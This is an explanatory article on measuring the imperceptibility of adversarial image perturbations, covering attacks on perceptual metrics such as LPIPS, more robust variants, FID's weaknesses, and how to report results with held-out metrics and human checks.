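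CIEDE2000 detects the colour changes that greyscale SSIM misses. In the earlier example, raising red by 0.03 and lowering green by about 0.015 left SSIM at exactly 1. On a mid-grey sRGB patch, this change gives a CIEDE2000 of about 6.5. Raising all three channels by 0.019 gives the same MSE but a CIEDE2000 of only about 1.8. However, the formula treats each pixel separately, so it does not account for texture that hides noise.

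MSE and SSIM also give every part of the picture equal weight, so damage to a face counts no more than damage to a blank wall. TOPIQ addresses this by using a network's later layers, which respond to objects, to weight the fine detail in its earlier layers. It learns from human quality ratings how to turn the result into a score.

### Fooling a learned metric

LPIPS and TOPIQ are neural networks, so they can have adversarial examples too. For a search that rewards low LPIPS, the worst case is an image that scores close to the seed but looks nothing like it. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, showed how to make one:

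1. Add slight noise to a photograph and record the LPIPS distance between the two versions.
2. Choose an unrelated picture as a target.
3. Move the photograph as near to the target as possible by L2 distance, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original within the recorded value.

Across 30 photographs, the resulting images were on average about 16 times as far from the original as the noisy copy by L2 distance, which lowers PSNR by 24 dB. Some looked very different from the original, yet their LPIPS distance from it was no greater than that of the slightly noisy copy. A norm ball, which caps pixel changes, would rule out most of these images, so a tester who optimises LPIPS should keep that constraint as well.

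The opposite attack produces a large distance between two images that look alike. Kettunen and colleagues used a small L2 change to raise the LPIPS distance to 3.1 times the average between different photographs in their collection. In a search, this error would lead the tester to reject good images.

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested how often such attacks reverse a metric's ranking. They used 12,227 cases in which everyone agreed which of two distorted patches was closer to the original, then altered the closer patch to make the metric rank it second. The PGD attack could change each value by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 4/255. The last three columns of the table give the share of initially correct rankings that each attack reversed. The transferred attack targeted only the AlexNet version of LPIPS and used a smaller set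 of cases. DISTS is another metric based on network features.

| Metric | Correct before attack | PGD | One altered pixel | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% | 12% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% | 26% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% | – |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% | 43% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% | 33% |

LPIPS was the most accurate metric before the attack, but PGD reversed most of its correct rankings. Rankings by L2 distance were much harder to reverse with PGD because a small perturbation can change the distance only slightly.

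LPIPS can also mislead when an attack does not target it. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, fooled a VGG-16 network with PGD, then made control images by adding each perturbation to a different photograph. The network mislabelled 99% of the adversarial images but only 7% of the controls. LPIPS computed with VGG-16 gave the adversarial images noticeably higher distances than the controls, although the perturbations in the two groups were similar. The difference nearly disappeared when LPIPS was computed with AlexNet or SqueezeNet. For another attack, which moves brightness between pixels, the scores differed with those networks too. Testers should at least avoid computing LPIPS with the network under attack.

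### Sturdier versions

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shift, flip, colour change and downscaling to both images, computes LPIPS, and averages the result over many repetitions. It also compares the raw pixels and more of the network's layers. Under the first attack, the images ended up only 3 times as far from the original as the noisy copy, instead of 16 times. Agreement with human choices stayed about the same, at 69.2%. However, a precise score needs at least 300 repetitions, and Ghildyal and Liu's transferred attack still reversed 33% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings.

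Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, instead trained the LPIPS weights on adversarially perturbed patches. On distortions produced by neural networks, a PGD attack at 8/255 lowered agreement with human judgments from 83.5% to 70.0% for ordinary LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also perturbed ImageNet photographs by up to 0.05 per value to raise LPIPS as far as possible. Nearly all the LPIPS scores exceeded 0.5, a level at which they expect people to see a difference, while R-LPIPS stayed low. They call the perturbations nearly imperceptible and count the high LPIPS scores as errors. But some of those scores may have been right, because 0.05 is almost 13/255 and most people in Redgrave and Czajka's study noticed noise of 4/255.

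R-LPIPS did much worse in a later test. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used NIGHTS, a collection of synthetic pictures that differ in features such as pose, colour and number of objects. They perturbed the reference image by up to 4/255; changing this image affects both comparisons at once. R-LPIPS's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. DreamSim, a leading metric with no protection against such attacks, fell from 96.2% to 0.5%.

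Their own metrics start from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and add adversarial training. The best version without further training on NIGHTS fell only from 92.3% to 81.9%. But on the small distorted patches that Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected, it fell from 74.1% to 26.8%.

This robustness can also be a drawback in testing. The network is trained to give nearly the same features for an image with and without perturbations of up to 4/255, so the resulting metric may be good at checking whether two pictures show similar things but poor at measuring faint noise, even noise that people can see.

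### Why the optimised metric is a poor judge

Any metric's score combines real quality with some error, so a search for the highest score tends to select images whose errors raise their scores. Suppose 1,000 candidates look equally good and the metric's errors follow a bell curve. The highest score will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error, on average. A gradient search can do worse, because it can change an image in ways that increase the error.

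An excellent score on the metric that the search optimised mainly shows that the search worked. To judge the images, a tester needs a held-out metric, one that was not used in the search or in choosing its settings.

The held-out metric should also work differently from the optimised one. In Ghildyal and Liu's experiment, the attack on the AlexNet version of LPIPS reversed 43% of the VGG version's correct rankings but only 12% of L2 distance's. If the search was guided by LPIPS, then MSE or SSIM is a better check than LPIPS with another network. If it was guided by MSE, PSNR adds no information, but SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS each can.

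### The weaknesses of FID

Guo and colleagues also list FID as a measure of imperceptibility, although it doesn't compare each altered image with its own seed. If a search replaced every cat photograph with a different cat photograph from the same source, FID could be close to zero. A single ruined image can also go undetected, because in a set of 1,000 it shifts the average of the features by only a thousandth of the distance its own features moved.

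Small sets make FID unreliable. With the usual 2,048 features, each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A thousand images can show variation in at most 999 of the 2,048 directions, so the matrix computed from them is incomplete. Even two random sets from the same source have a positive FID. The difference between their averages alone contributes about 2V/N, where V is the total variance of the features and N is the number of images in each set, so this contribution is ten times as large for 100 images as for 1,000.

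Much of this error cancels when the altered images come from the same originals as the comparison set, so it is best to compare attacks only on the seeds where all of them succeeded.

Preprocessing also matters. Inception-v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so using it on CIFAR-10 means enlarging each image more than nine times in each direction. Different interpolation methods smooth the perturbation by different amounts.

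### What recent papers report

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use SSIM, LPIPS and FID to judge how visible their attack is. On one driving system in common traffic scenes, it had an average SSIM of 0.881, an LPIPS of 0.141 and an FID of 23.2. These were the best scores among the attacks they compared. That supports calling the attack the least distorting of the group, but not "imperceptible", because none of the three metrics has a threshold at which changes become invisible to people.

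Nafi and colleagues report each score with a plus-or-minus figure. In their tests of black-box attacks on CIFAR-10, DASH had an SSIM of 0.9585 ± 0.0007 and an FID of 30.1 ± 0.4. A set of images has only one FID, so that spread must come from repeated runs or different subsets. If the SSIM spread has the same origin, it shows that the average is stable, but not how low the worst image scored.

In the same tests, the ranking of attacks depended heavily on the metric. Of the four attacks, Sign Flip had the best LPIPS (0.0025) but the worst SSIM (0.939) and FID (57.6), so an author who reported only one metric could have ranked it first or last.

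Dai and colleagues report nine quality indices. Six compare each image with its original: PSNR, multi-scale SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS, TOPIQ and a measure of change in the coarse detail. NIQE and CLIP-IQA score the altered image alone, and FID compares the two sets of images. The ranking of attacks again depends on the index. OPS, the attack with the highest success rate, scored much worse than PGD on LPIPS and on FID (143 against 41), but better on NIQE (6.75 against 8.29, where lower is better).

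In their comparison at equal success rates, MI-FGSM needed a cap of 22/255 to succeed about half the time, while the stronger MDCSMEF needed only 6/255.

Using nine indices doesn't make the evaluation independent. Dai and colleagues chose the weight of their penalty separately for each attack, to get the best quality scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the final results. The scores were not in the loss, but they influenced the settings, so the reported improvements are probably somewhat too large. Choosing the weight on other images would have avoided this. They also had no human raters, which they name as a limitation.

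### A sample report

The table shows how a tester might report an MSE-guided search on CIFAR-10. The figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Seeds | The 950 of 1,000 test images that the model labelled correctly |
| Radius | At most 7/255 per pixel value, checked after rounding |
| Optimised metric | MSE over red, green and blue together, values from 0 to 1, reported as PSNR with MAX = 1 |
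| Held-out metrics | SSIM with an 11 by 11 Gaussian window, averaged over three channels; CIEDE2000 averaged over pixels, sRGB; program versions named |
| Success | 912 of 950 (96%); 703 of 950 (74%) with a PSNR of at least 40 dB |
| PSNR of successes | Median 42.1 dB; worst twentieth below 36.5 dB; worst 31.8 dB |
| SSIM of successes | Median 0.991; worst twentieth below 0.962; worst 0.870 |
| CIEDE2000 of successes | Median 1.8; worst twentieth above 3.6; worst 6.2 |
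| Manifold check | Autoencoder error 31% above the seed's; 30% for random noise of equal length |
| Human check | 50 people, 1,400 judgements each of unaltered images and of altered ones at 40 dB or more; flagged 20% and 23% |

The search found an adversarial example with a PSNR of 40 dB or higher for about three-quarters of the seeds. People flagged altered images three percentage points more often than unaltered ones, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. If the tester had set a margin of five points in advance, the images would fail the equivalence test, so the tester shouldn't call them imperceptible. The autoencoder check provides no evidence that the altered images lie nearer the data manifold than noisy copies do. The tester should also show the worst images so readers can judge them directly.

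If a report omits the radius, readers can't rule out large local changes, even when the PSNR is high. The scores may not be comparable with anyone else's if the value range and program settings are missing, and if the colour handling is missing too, the tint could have changed despite a high SSIM.

The number and choice of seeds affect the success rate. If a model already mislabels 15% of the test images, counting them as successes would give an attack that does nothing a 15% success rate. Fazlija and colleagues' proposed definition of an adversarial example therefore requires the model to have labelled the original correctly. A reader can't rank two attacks that differ in both success and quality unless the report gives their success rates at a fixed quality level. The images from the less successful attack may look cleaner only because it failed on the harder seeds.

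If the only quality score reported is the metric that the search optimised, readers learn how well the search optimised it but little about how the images look. Reporting an average without a measure of spread is nearly as uninformative, because the average can hide a few badly damaged images.

Without a manifold check, the results can show that the images are close to their seeds, but not that they are probable among real images. Without a human check, a paper can report "PSNR above 40 dB" but can't justify calling the changes "imperceptible". The description of a human check needs enough detail for others to repeat it. Fazlija and colleagues found that earlier studies often left out who took part, how the researchers screened them and whether they paid attention.
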